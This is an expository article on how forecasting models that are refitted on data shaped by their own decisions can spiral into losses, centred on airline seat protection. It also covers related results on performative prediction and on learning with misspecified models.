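# When a deployed learning system trains on data shaped by its own decisions, and its errors reinforce themselves

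## How a system comes to learn from the results of its own decisions

Many organisations use a statistical model to make routine decisions, such as how many seats to sell at a discount, whom to offer a loan, or which patients to telephone after they leave hospital. The organisation records what follows, retrains the model by refitting it on the new records, and then uses the updated version. Those records are affected by the model's earlier decisions. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from people it lent to. If the model does not account for this effect, each refit can move it further from its purpose, even though its forecasts may look accurate throughout. The best-understood case is still the airlines' control of discount seats, where the problem is called spiral-down.

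### One flight at two fares

An airline might sell the 100 seats on a flight in two fare classes, one priced at 400 and the other at 100. BOAC, the forerunner of British Airways, began selling seats at two prices in the early 1970s, when it offered a lower fare to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. The discount tickets could fill seats that would otherwise fly empty. But the discount customers booked first, so the airline had to decide how many seats to keep for people who would book late and pay in full. That number is called the protection level. McGill and van Ryzin explain in *Revenue Management* (1999) that an airline turns full-fare passengers away if it protects too few seats and flies with empty seats if it protects too many. No fixed percentage worked, because booking behaviour varied too much between flights.

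Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed a rule in 1972 that airlines still build on. van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, derive it by looking at one seat at a time. Suppose x seats remain and somebody asks for a ticket at 100. Selling brings in 100 for certain. Refusing keeps the x-th seat for the high fare, and that seat sells at 400 only if at least x high-fare customers turn up. Write D for the number who do. The airline should then hold back one more seat as long as

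400 × P(D ≥ x) > 100, or P(D ≥ x) > 0.25.

The probability falls as x grows, since a fortieth high-fare customer is less likely than a tenth, so there is a single cut-off. With fares of 400 and 100, it is the level that high-fare demand has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. For any high fare p₁ and low fare p₂, the protection level y is the (1 − p₂/p₁) quantile of forecast high-fare demand D, so P(D ≤ y) = 1 − p₂/p₁. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, the 0.75 quantile is 46.7, so the airline protects 47 seats and sells at most 53 at the low fare.

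The rule calculates correctly from D, but it assumes that D is the same whether the low fare is open or closed. Van Ryzin and Talluri call this a weakness of the standard models. The assumption would hold only if the conditions on cheap tickets kept out everyone willing to pay more, and if the fares were so far apart that nobody who was refused the cheap ticket would buy the expensive one. American Airlines tried to meet the first requirement with its early discounts, which required customers to book 30 days ahead, stay at least seven days and forgo refunds, but conditions like these still let in some people who would have paid more. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still gives the assumption that fare classes are independent as the main limitation of the classical models.

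When a customer willing to pay the high fare buys the low one because it is open, that is buy-down. Sell-up is the reverse: a customer who would prefer the low fare finds it closed and buys the high one. Talluri and van Ryzin (2001), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, give an example in which 30 per cent of arriving customers buy an 800-dollar ticket if the airline offers nothing else. Once it adds a 500-dollar ticket that requires booking three weeks ahead, only 10 per cent buy the dear one, because a fifth of all arrivals are business travellers who can plan that early. The same customers arrive in both cases. (The cheaper ticket still pays for itself here, raising average revenue per arrival from 240 to 280 dollars, since leisure travellers buy it too. Buy-down does harm when the seller leaves it out of the calculation.)

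### The forecast, the decision and the record

Now suppose the 100-seat flight runs every week, and 90 people want to travel each time. All of them would pay 400 if necessary, but they take the 100 fare if it is open. The revenue manager, who does not know this, protects 47 seats on the first flight and then uses each flight's high-fare sales as the forecast for the next. Because the forecast is a single number, every quantile equals that number, so Littlewood's rule protects exactly as many seats as the previous flight sold at 400.

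| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at 100 | Sold at 400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 53 | 37 | 20,100 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 | 27 | 17,100 |
| 3 | 27 | 73 | 17 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 17 | 83 | 7 | 11,100 |
| 5 | 7 | 90 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9,000 |

On the first flight, 53 people buy at the low fare before it closes, and the other 37 pay 400. That is close to the forecast mean of 40, so nothing looks wrong. But the manager now protects ten fewer seats, so ten more people find the low fare open and ten fewer pay 400. By the sixth flight, the forecast of zero high-fare sales is exactly right. Retraining now returns the same forecast and protection level every week, which makes this a fixed point. The flight earns 9,000, whereas closing the low fare from the start would have earned 36,000 from the same ninety people.

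Real customers are more mixed than this, and real forecasts average over many flights. The outcome also depends on details such as how many people want to travel. If 120 such people wanted to travel instead of 90, the airline would sell all 47 protected seats at the high fare and keep protecting 47. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives theorems for when the number of protected seats falls. The steps are familiar from practice. Belobaba's 2008 MIT lecture slides, *Airline Revenue Management*, describe them in traditional airline systems, which record past buy-down as low-fare demand, forecast too little high-fare demand, protect too few seats, and so allow more buy-down.

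An airline's sales cannot exceed the seats on offer, so when a fare class sells out, the records don't show how many more people would have bought. Forecasters have long corrected for this gap, which is called censoring. The high-fare record in the table has no such gap, because ten seats flew empty on the first flight and everybody who wanted a 400 ticket after the low fare closed got one. Correcting for censoring would therefore leave the 37 unchanged.

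Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) make the point in general form in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, an earlier and shorter paper under the same title. They assume that the manager keeps counting customers after the last seat is sold. The count still depends on the protection level, because that level determines how many flexible customers find the low fare closed. They therefore argue that "demand for high-fare tickets" is not well defined unless one specifies what else is for sale.

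### Two ingredients

The descent needs a model that omits the effect of the system's own decisions, and it needs refitting on data that carry that effect.

The omission makes the model misspecified. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) defines a model as misspecified if no single setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of results under every action the decision maker can take. In the airline's case, the action is the choice of protection level ℓ. Kleywegt and colleagues write G(ℓ, x) for the probability that the recorded high-fare number is at most x when the protection level is ℓ. The manager fits one distribution H(x), which does not depend on ℓ. As long as G varies with ℓ, no choice of H can match it at every protection level.

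Take away either ingredient and the flight in the table behaves differently. A manager who never refits keeps 47 seats protected and earns 20,100 a week, well short of 36,000 but steady. A manager whose model includes sell-up gets a different rule altogether. van Ryzin and Talluri give a version in which a refused low-fare customer buys the high fare with probability q. With fares of 400 and 100, the airline should then accept a low-fare request only if

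100 ≥ (1 − q) × 400 × P(D > x) + 400q.

If q is above one quarter, the last term alone exceeds 100 and the low fare should stay closed, whatever the forecast of D. A modest amount of sell-up therefore changes the policy greatly, and the decision depends heavily on q. Yet van Ryzin and Talluri report that the values in use were often "simply made-up, reasonable-sounding numbers". A purchase at 400 is recorded the same way whether the buyer wanted that ticket all along or had just found the cheaper one closed. According to Belobaba's slides, sell-up can be observed only when the lower class is closed. In the table, those closures stop after the fourth flight, so the loop no longer produces the data that would expose it.

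### Errors, drift and noise

An ordinary modelling error causes a fixed loss, but the loss can grow when the model is updated with data that its own decisions shaped. Kleywegt and colleagues show this with a flight of 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The manager expects 75 high-fare customers on average. In fact, about 50 people buy only the low fare, 50 buy only the high fare, and 50 buy either but prefer the cheaper. The best protection level, which is the number of seats reserved for the high fare, is 95. The manager's model gives 70, so its error is limited. When the manager then adjusts the level from observed sales, it falls to the worst possible value in ten simulated runs, even when it starts at 100, so the updates do more damage than the original error.

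A recession or a new competitor could also reduce high-fare sales. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of the machine-learning literature, separates exogenous changes in data, which arise outside the deployed model, from endogenous ones, which its use causes. The ageing of a hospital's patients is exogenous, since it happens whatever software the hospital runs. A model that predicts who will need readmission, and so triggers extra care, causes an endogenous change in the link between a patient's characteristics and readmission. The standard response to either kind of drift is to retrain the model. This is sensible when the patient population is ageing, but retraining causes the next decline in the table.

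It is hard to tell the two apart from the records. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts changes in data by causal origin and finds that they leave different statistical patterns. For instance, a change in the outcome can reduce a model's accuracy while the distribution of its inputs stays the same. The ninety travellers produce that pattern, because the same people arrive but fewer of them pay 400. A rival's seat sale would produce it too, so the pattern can rule out some causes but can't establish which one is responsible.

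More data would not help the manager in the table, because the example has no noise to average out. If the manager had averaged a thousand flights at each protection level before changing it, the averages would still have been 37, 27 and 17. Dai and colleagues prove a stronger result for a seller who chooses between two prices using a misspecified model of demand. Even with unlimited sales data and a learning method that sometimes tries the other price, the seller can settle permanently on the wrong one.

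### Forecasts that make themselves true, and forecasts that do not

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which depositors believe the bank is failing, withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition that Merton left implicit: at least some of the people involved must mistake the result for proof that the belief was right from the start. The revenue manager makes this mistake by reading 27 high-fare sales as thin demand, and a medical team could make it too. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that gives a patient a high probability of death. Doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the death enters the next round of training data as a correct prediction.

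Other forecasts make themselves wrong. When a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. The literature calls these loops self-negating or self-defeating, and Merton called such prophecies "suicidal". The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem fatal to economic forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his 1928 argument that any forecast published with authority would change the outcome and so make itself wrong.

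A forecast can change the outcome it predicts and still come true. Let ŷ be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will take a road, and R(ŷ) the share who take it after hearing the forecast. The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes it a fixed point of R. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a fixed point always exists if R is continuous, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to its right edge has to meet the diagonal. Repeatedly refitting the forecast to the latest outcome may not find it, however. If R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, a forecast of one half is correct, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 and then publishes each day's result as the next day's forecast will see 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8, indefinitely. Dai and colleagues find that a seller choosing between two prices similarly fails to settle on one when each price generates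 evidence against the demand model that recommended it.

A self-defeating loop produces large errors that somebody will notice, but in a self-fulfilling loop the errors shrink as the forecast approaches its fixed point. Even a correct forecast is not necessarily a good one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of predictions that match outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation between cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reach the same conclusion through performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they predict. They show that data gathered at a stable point do not refute the model, though a better one may exist. The spiral-down is also a self-fulfilling loop, although its forecast comes exactly true only at the bottom. On the way down, each forecast is a little too high, which a manager could take as a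 reason to lower the next one.

### Where evidence can come from

The kind of evidence matters more than usual here because comparing a forecast with what happened, the usual check, can fail. A proof shows what follows from stated assumptions about customers and refitting, but not how often real markets meet those assumptions. A simulation can test the same customers under two different systems, which no airline can do, but programmers have to specify how those customers behave. Company records cover real buyers, but only under the decisions the company made, and a fall in high-fare sales has many possible causes.

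Biggs considers experiments the strongest proof that a false belief can make itself true, but doubts that they are feasible for most of the processes sociologists care about. An airline can run one more easily, by closing the low fare on a few randomly chosen flights and counting how many people pay 400. It loses the business of customers who would have paid 100 but won't pay 400.

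## Proof that airline seat controls can spiral down

Boyd, Kambour and Tama demonstrated the spiral-down by simulation in 2001, and some airline practitioners already knew of it. In a 2006 paper, Kleywegt and colleagues set out to prove when it happens, without proposing a theory of how airline customers really choose. The revenue manager in their model forecasts well and applies Littlewood's rule correctly. The manager's only mistake is to treat high-fare demand as independent of the protection level. The paper gives conditions under which this mistake drives the protection level down flight after flight.

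### What the manager counts

A flight has c seats, a high fare p₁ and a low fare p₂. Some customers buy only at the high fare, some buy only at the low fare, and flexible customers buy at the low fare if it is open and at the high fare otherwise. Customers can arrive in any order. The airline closes the low fare once only ℓ seats remain, where ℓ is the protection level.

Let A be the number of customers who buy only at the high fare, F the number of flexible customers, and F(ℓ) the number of flexible customers who arrive before the low fare closes. If the manager keeps counting after the plane is full, the recorded high-fare demand is

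X = A + F − F(ℓ).

If the manager records only sales, the count leaves out anyone who arrives after the last seat is sold. The count is then A(ℓ) + min{ℓ, A − A(ℓ) + F − F(ℓ)}, where A(ℓ) is the number of high-fare-only customers who arrive before the low fare closes. Both versions of the count contain F(ℓ), which falls as the protection level rises.

The manager begins with a level ℓ₀ and observes a count X₁ on the first flight. The manager then makes a new forecast from this count, applies Littlewood's rule to get ℓ₁, and uses ℓ₁ on the second flight. The rule picks the γ quantile of the forecast, where γ = 1 − p₂/p₁. The theory requires only that, if the distribution of the counts converges, the forecast converges to the same distribution. The level can therefore converge only to a value of ℓ that is the γ quantile of the counts that ℓ itself produces. This condition does not depend on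 revenue, so the limit may be the best level, the worst or anything between.

### When every customer would pay the high fare

In the simplest case, every flight has exactly d customers, all of them flexible, and the best policy is never to open the low fare. Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, restates the 2006 propositions for this case. The manager counts every customer, keeps all the counts, and sets the next protection level to the smallest count that is at least as large as a share γ of them.

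The low fare sells c − ℓ seats before it closes, and everybody who comes later counts as high-fare demand. For any ℓ between 0 and c, the count is therefore

X = d − (c − ℓ) = ℓ − (c − d),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose first that demand is below capacity, so that c − d seats fly empty. Each count is then either c − d below the protection level or zero. The level never rises, because adding a count at or below the current quantile cannot raise the quantile. The level also cannot stay at a positive value forever, because each flight would add a count below that value and the share of such counts would approach one. Once the share reaches γ, the level drops to a lower count. Only finitely many counts are possible, because each is either zero or the starting level minus a multiple of c − d. The level therefore reaches zero after a finite number of flights and stays there.

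If demand equals capacity, the formula reduces to X = ℓ, so any starting protection level produces data that match it. On a flight with 60 seats, 60 customers and fares of 400 and 100, a manager who starts by protecting all 60 seats earns 24,000 every time, while one who starts by protecting 10 earns 9,000, even though both have perfect forecasts.

If demand exceeds capacity, the count is above the protection level by d − c, so by the same argument in reverse, the level rises until it equals d. Suppose 70 customers want the 60 seats and the manager starts by protecting none. Sixty people buy at 100, and the manager counts the ten who find the plane full as high-fare demand. The next flight protects ten seats, the one after that protects twenty, and from the seventh flight every seat sells at 400. Refitting the model leads to the best policy in this case, even though the model is as wrong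 as before.

This upward spiral depends on counting the people the airline turned away. A manager who recorded only sales would see exactly ℓ high-fare tickets sold on each of these full flights, and the level would stay at its starting value.

### Sixty seats and fifty customers

Eijken works through an example of a flight with 60 seats, 50 flexible customers and fares of 400 and 100. The manager starts by protecting every seat, which is the best possible protection level.

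| Flights | Seats protected | Sold at 100 | Sold at 400 | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |

Revenue reaches its minimum at flight 257, though the protection level later drops one more step. Each flight has 60 seats and only 50 customers, so the last ten seats always stay empty, and protecting them doesn't stop anyone from buying the cheap ticket. Over the first 256 flights, the airline takes in about 2.3 million, compared with 5.1 million if it had never updated the level.

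The steps come at flights 5, 17, 65, 257 and 1,025 because of the fares. With fares of 400 and 100, γ is 0.75, so the level drops when no more than a quarter of the counts on record are at least as high as the current level. The first flight leaves a count of 50 and the next three leave counts of 40, so after flight 4 the 50 is a quarter of the record and the level drops for flight 5. The four counts of 40 or more make up a quarter of the record after flight 16, those 16 counts make up a quarter after flight 64, and so on. Each step down therefore comes about four times as late as the one before.

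In general, the record has to grow by a factor of p₁/p₂ between steps down, so the level falls faster when the fares are close together. If the low fare were 200, the record would only have to double each time, and every customer would be paying the low fare by flight 17. The climb with 70 customers took ten flights for a related reason. At fares of 400 and 100, the level rises as soon as more than a quarter of the counts exceed it, but falls only when three quarters lie below it.

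The earlier example with 100 seats reached its lowest point in six flights because its manager used only the latest sales. Using the whole record slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. The decline then lasts until flight 257, which would take almost five years with weekly flights or more than eight months with daily ones. For most of that time, from flight 65 through flight 256, the manager sees 192 identical results.

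### Random demand and the ratio of the fares

Part of this result still holds when the number of customers varies. Eijken shows that if all customers are flexible and demand is random but always below capacity, no count can exceed the protection level that produced it, so the level can only fall or stay the same.

The 2006 paper also treats a manager who fits a normal distribution. It assumes that the count on each flight is normal, with a mean equal to the current protection level and a standard deviation σ that the manager knows. This resembles the case in which demand equals capacity, since on average the airline counts as many high-fare customers as it protected seats for. The manager averages all the counts so far and adds zσ, where z is the γ quantile of the standard normal distribution. Substituting one flight's level into the next gives

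expected ℓₖ = ℓₖ₋₁ + zσ/k,

where k is the number of flights so far.

If the low fare is more than half the high fare, γ is below one half and z is negative. The manager then protects slightly fewer seats than the average count. The next count is centred on this lower number and pulls the average down. The manager again protects slightly fewer seats than the new average. The steps shrink as k grows, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the level falls without bound. A negative protection level has the same effect as zero. If the low fare is less than half the high fare, z is positive and the level rises without bound.

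At exactly one half, z is zero and only noise moves the level. The level converges to a random value, normally distributed around the starting level with variance π²σ²/6. For σ = 10, the standard deviation is about 13 seats, so two identical flights could easily settle 15 or 20 seats apart purely because of chance differences in their early counts.

The drift is slow after the first few flights. With fares of 1 and 0.7, σ = 10 and a starting level of 50, the expected level is about 35 after ten flights, 23 after a hundred and 11 after a thousand.

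The fare ratio above which the level falls depends on the distribution. When both the counts and the manager's forecast are exponential, the level falls if p₂/p₁ is above 1/e, or about 0.37. At fares of 400 and 160, a ratio of 0.4, the level would spiral up in the normal case and down in the exponential one. Eijken considers it realistic for fare ratios to be high enough to make the level fall in both cases. But Kleywegt and colleagues described normally distributed counts as unrealistic and studied them because so many earlier models had used them.

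A fare ratio below these thresholds does not always protect an airline. The flight in the table has a ratio of only 0.25, and its protection level still falls as low as it can. The normal and exponential results assume that counts match the protection level on average, but every count in the table is either ten below that level or zero.

The fares also limit how much the airline can lose. If the low fare is always open, the plane carries at least as many passengers as under any other policy, and each pays at least p₂. The airline therefore keeps at least a fraction p₂/p₁ of the best possible revenue. In the table it keeps exactly that minimum, a quarter. In the normal case the level falls only when the low fare is more than half the high one, so the airline loses less than half of that revenue.

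### A busy flight with random arrivals

In Kleywegt and colleagues' example of a single wrong calculation followed by refitting, an airline sells 100 seats at fares of 1 and 0.7. Customers arrive at random at an average rate of 1.5 per unit of time over 100 units, so an average of 150 customers arrive for the 100 seats. In the first third of the period, all customers want only the low fare. In the second third they are flexible, and in the last they want only the high fare. The manager knows the overall arrival rate but believes that the first half of the period brings only low-fare customers and the second half only high-fare ones.

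The manager therefore expects 75 high-fare customers and protects 70 seats, the 0.3 quantile of a Poisson distribution with mean 75. Counting the flexible customers, about 100 people would pay the high fare, so the best level is 95, the 0.3 quantile of a Poisson distribution with mean 100. Expected revenue is roughly 96 when the airline protects 95 seats, 91 when it protects 70 and 71 when it protects none. Using the wrong model once loses about 6 per cent of revenue, and refitting it raises the loss to about a quarter.

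The simulated manager recorded only high-fare sales and adjusted the protection level by stochastic approximation, a method that makes a small correction after each flight instead of fitting a whole distribution. The usual version for finding a quantile raises the level if high-fare sales on the latest flight exceed it and lowers it otherwise. On this flight, high-fare sales could hardly ever exceed the number of protected seats, because the customers who wanted only the high fare arrived after the low fare had closed. Nearly every correction was therefore downward, even when the plane was full and the airline was turning away people who would have paid the high fare. The level slid towards zero over the 2,000 flights of each run.

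### Whether it helps to count everybody

In the sixty-seat table, as in the earlier six-flight one, everybody gets a ticket, so recording every customer makes no difference. Even a complete count of high-fare demand excludes F(ℓ), the flexible people who bought at 100.

On the busy flight, by contrast, a complete count would have helped. With 70 seats protected, the 30 low-fare seats sell out to customers who want only the low fare before any flexible customer arrives, so F(ℓ) is zero. About 100 people ask for a high-fare ticket, but only 70 can get one. A manager who counted all of them would raise the protection level to 95, the best value, and the counts at 95 would confirm that choice. The spiral on this flight therefore occurs only when the records are incomplete and the model is wrong, whereas a wrong model is enough to cause the one in the table.

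Littlewood's rule is correct if no customer is flexible, all the low-fare customers arrive first, and the manager counts every high-fare customer, even when no seats are left. X then equals A at every protection level, so there is no feedback and no spiral. If the manager instead records only sales, censoring makes the count depend on ℓ again.

Shops face this second problem when they forecast demand from sales. In the simulations of *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a standard smoothing method treats sales during a stock-out as total demand. The forecast falls, the shop holds less stock, and it runs out more often. *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) studies the wider class of stocking problems in which demand depends on the decision but the decision maker's model treats it as fixed.

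Most flights presumably carry a mixture of customers, so the spiral may stop partway down. Eijken simulates a 100-seat flight with an average of 25 customers who buy only the high fare, 25 who buy only the low fare and 50 who are flexible. The flexible customers arrive evenly over the booking period, the low-fare ones mostly early and the high-fare ones mostly late. The manager counts everyone. With fares of 1 and 0.7, the best level is about 58.

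On this flight, half of all the customers who arrive before the low fare closes are flexible, so the average count is 25 + ℓ/2. At the best level, which protects 58 seats, the average count is only 54. A manager who fits a normal distribution then subtracts a margin of four or five seats, and the level falls until it reaches about 41, where the average count minus the margin is also 41. It stops there because some passengers will always choose the high fare. The revenue loss at that level is only about 1 per cent.

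The thesis reports a much worse result: under the normal forecast, the level fell to −12 and revenue dropped by 7 per cent. That cannot be right for the flight it describes, because the count averages at least 25 and the margin subtracted from it is under five seats. The calculation probably used the variance of 75 where the formula needs its square root, which would produce a level close to −12. The level also fell under the other two forecasting methods in the simulation, which agrees with the theory.

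### What the model of one flight leaves out

In these models, nobody overrules the forecast. *Censored Data Forecasting* calls the collapse of stock in its own simulation unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts by judgement. An airline's staff could do the same, but they would have less evidence of the problem. A shopkeeper who sees an empty shelf knows to order more. In the sixty-seat example, the manager sees ten empty seats on every flight and fewer high-fare sales than protected seats, both of which look like reasons to offer more discounts. A correction based on those figures alone would probably speed up the spiral. The fall in revenue from 20,000 to 17,000 after the first update is a better warning, provided that staff don't attribute it to a weak market.

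The manager in the model also sets the protection level before booking opens and keeps it until departure, whereas airlines divide the booking period into stages and revise their levels at the start of each one. Airlines also sell many fare classes, but the theorems cover only two. These differences don't remove the mistake about flexible customers, but they could change how quickly the error grows.

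The model also leaves out other flights and other airlines. A traveller who finds the low fare closed may take a later departure or go to a competitor, which reduces the benefit of closing it. Later simulations of whole airline markets include these choices. The model draws customers from the same population for every flight, so nobody learns from past trips that cheap seats now stay open longer. The flight counts in the table therefore reflect the arithmetic of one forecasting method and can't be used to estimate how fast an airline would lose money.

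### Adding buy-up to the model

The obvious repair is a model with sell-up, also called buy-up, in which a customer refused the low fare pays the high fare with a fixed probability q. *Comment on Modified Fare Ratio in a Two-Class Static Revenue Management Model* points out that well-known books by Talluri and van Ryzin and by Phillips treat even this simple model incorrectly, although Brumelle and colleagues had established the correct formula in 1990.

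Eijken added a fixed q to the rule for the mixed flight. The protection level still fell when q was 0.5. At 0.7 it held roughly steady when the forecast came from the record of past counts. But 0.7 is also the ratio of the two fares, so at that value a refused customer is worth as much on average as a certain sale at the low fare. The rule then protects as many seats as the forecast allows, so the steady level doesn't show that the model describes customers correctly. Eijken was also unsure which q was right for the simulated flight, because that depends on whether the calculation should include people who want only the high fare.

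A manager could instead estimate q from the bookings. Cooper and Li (2012), in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice*, study a manager who does this over a sequence of flights, updating both the estimates and the limit on low-fare seats. The buy-up model is still misspecified. They prove that, under some assumptions, the estimates and the limits converge. They compare the revenue at the point of convergence with what the airline would earn if the manager knew how customers behaved, and conclude that the buy-up model "often works reasonably well even when it is misspecified".

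The sixty-seat flight suggests why a rough allowance for buy-up can be enough. With 50 seats protected, the airline refuses the low fare to 40 people, and all 40 pay 400. A manager who could identify them would estimate q as 1 and close the low fare permanently. But the manager has to make this correction early, because once only 10 seats are protected, the airline no longer refuses anybody.

Cooper and Li also stress that it is important to understand how the estimates change with the decisions. On Eijken's mixed flight, customers who want only the low fare tend to book early, so the people refused late in the booking period are mostly flexible. No single value of q, the share of refused customers who buy up, is therefore correct for every protection level. About 91 per cent buy up if the airline protects 20 seats, about 78 per cent if it protects 58, and 67 per cent if it never opens the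 low fare.

With fares of 1 and 0.7, a manager who protects 58 seats and estimates q at 0.78 would conclude that the low fare should never open. Closing it would lower the next estimate to 0.67, which would justify opening it again. The mistake costs fairly little here, since the flight earns about 75 with the low fare closed throughout and about 79 at the best protection level.

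## Proofs about sellers and other decision makers who learn with a wrong model

Refitting a wrong model cut revenue by three quarters on the sixty-seat flight, but by about 1 per cent on Eijken's mixed flight. Economists and operations researchers have tried to explain this difference, mostly by studying simpler decisions than seat control, such as what price to charge or how much work to delegate.

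### Beliefs that fit their own evidence

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where such learning can settle. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action given a belief, and that belief fits the results of the action as closely as the model allows. The name refers to John Nash's equilibrium, in which beliefs must be correct, and to Robert Berk's 1966 work on what a Bayesian learner ends up believing when every hypothesis the learner considers is false.

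Suppose the decision maker takes action x with probability σ(x), and write Q for the true distribution of results Y and Q_θ for the distribution under parameter values θ. The best-fitting θ minimises

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ln(Q(Y | x) / Q_θ(Y | x))],

where the sum runs over the actions. Each expectation is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. An action with σ(x) = 0 drops out of the sum, so the evidence places no limit on what the decision maker believes about actions never taken. When the noise is normal with a known variance, minimising K amounts to least squares, with each action weighted by how often it occurs.

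Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium, and that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The resting points in the airline theorems have the same structure, with the forecast as the belief and the protection level as the action.

Their first example is a monopolist with no costs who can charge either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller assumes average sales at price p are a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points is 42 − 4p, which these limits rule out.

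If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3p, which predicts sales of 34 exactly. But it predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price to 10 and sells only 2 units. The lines that fit this new result, such as 37 − 3.5p, all predict more revenue at the low price, so the seller cannot settle on either price.

In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The fitted line is then 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price and leaves the seller indifferent. It predicts too few sales at 2 and too many at 10. Yet actual revenue also averages (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7, so a seller who compared average revenue with the forecast would find no error. The mistake costs the seller 2 per cent of the revenue from always charging 2.

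In another of their examples, a wrong model does harm that a slightly richer wrong model would avoid. A worker chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax and doesn't realise that the marginal rate rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of z is z²/200. Somebody earning about 50 pays about a quarter of it in tax but loses half of any further earnings. A worker who assumes that tax is a fixed share of income will estimate that share at a quarter and work too hard.

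A worker who instead fits a straight line with its own intercept chooses the right level of effort. Chance variation in income from year to year reveals the slope of the tax schedule around the worker's usual income. If this variation is normally distributed, the fitted slope equals the expected marginal rate. The line gives the wrong tax for much higher or lower incomes, but the choice of effort depends only on the slope. Such a simplification may be deliberate, and Esponda and Pouzo (2026) include deliberate simplifications in their survey of learning with misspecified models.

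### Blaming circumstances

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study somebody who overestimates their own ability and never revises that view. The person does learn about outside circumstances, such as a teammate's talent. In their simplest version, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is ability, φ is the state of the circumstances, e is the action and L is the loss from an action that doesn't match them. The best action is therefore e = φ. A manager with a talented teammate should delegate a lot, for instance, and one with a weak teammate should delegate little.

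In a numerical example, true ability and true circumstances are both zero, the manager believes that a is 10, and each unit of mismatch reduces output by 0.8 units. (The theorems require a smooth loss curve, but rounding off the corner at zero would change little.) The manager starts with the correct belief about φ, holds each action long enough for the noise to average out, and after each round revises the belief about φ to explain the latest average output.

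| Round | Action | Output expected | Output obtained | New belief about φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −5.6 |
| 2 | −5.6 | 4.4 | −4.4 | −10.5 |
| 3 | −10.5 | −0.5 | −8.4 | −14.9 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −4.9 | −11.9 | −18.8 |
| Limit | −50 | −40 | −40 | −50 |

The first action is the best one, but its output falls 10 short of what the manager expected. The manager blames the teammate and delegates less. That lowers output, which the manager takes as further proof of the teammate's weakness. The gap between expected and actual output shrinks each round, from 10 to 8.9 to 7.9, while output keeps falling. If the manager could not have changed the action, the belief would have stopped at −5.6 and output would have stayed at zero.

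A larger penalty for choosing the wrong action makes the result worse. If each unit of mismatch caused a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the manager's belief would fall to −100 and the total loss would rise from 40 to 90. The manager attributes the damage from their own choices to circumstances, so more damage makes the circumstances seem worse.

Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager who believes that a is −10 is pleasantly surprised at first and becomes too optimistic about the teammate. But acting on that optimism lowers output, which is evidence against it. The belief about the teammate settles at 5.6 and the loss at 4.4. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this version of the model the loss cannot exceed the original underestimate of ability.

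Learning is sure to be self-defeating in this way if the best action rises with φ and either falls with ability or doesn't depend on it. Delegation meets this condition, because a manager should delegate more when the teammate is better and less when the manager is a better worker. If the best action rises with both φ and ability, learning can still be self-defeating, provided the action depends sufficiently less on ability than on φ.

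Overconfidence does no lasting harm if output depends on ability and circumstances only through a single combined quantity. Suppose the manager chooses how hard to work, and the right effort depends on the team's total ability, a + φ. The manager will still overestimate a and underestimate φ, but the two errors cancel in the total, which the manager learns from output, so the manager chooses the right effort. The decision is protected because the data can't separate the two causes, which statisticians usually regard as a handicap.

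Overconfidence can also survive when the manager checks the whole distribution of differences between actual and predicted output. Once the belief and action have settled, that distribution is exactly what the manager expects from random noise. Heidhues and colleagues note that this match would not hold if the manager had to keep taking two different actions. The manager misjudges how output changes between the two actions, so the average error would differ from zero for at least one of them.

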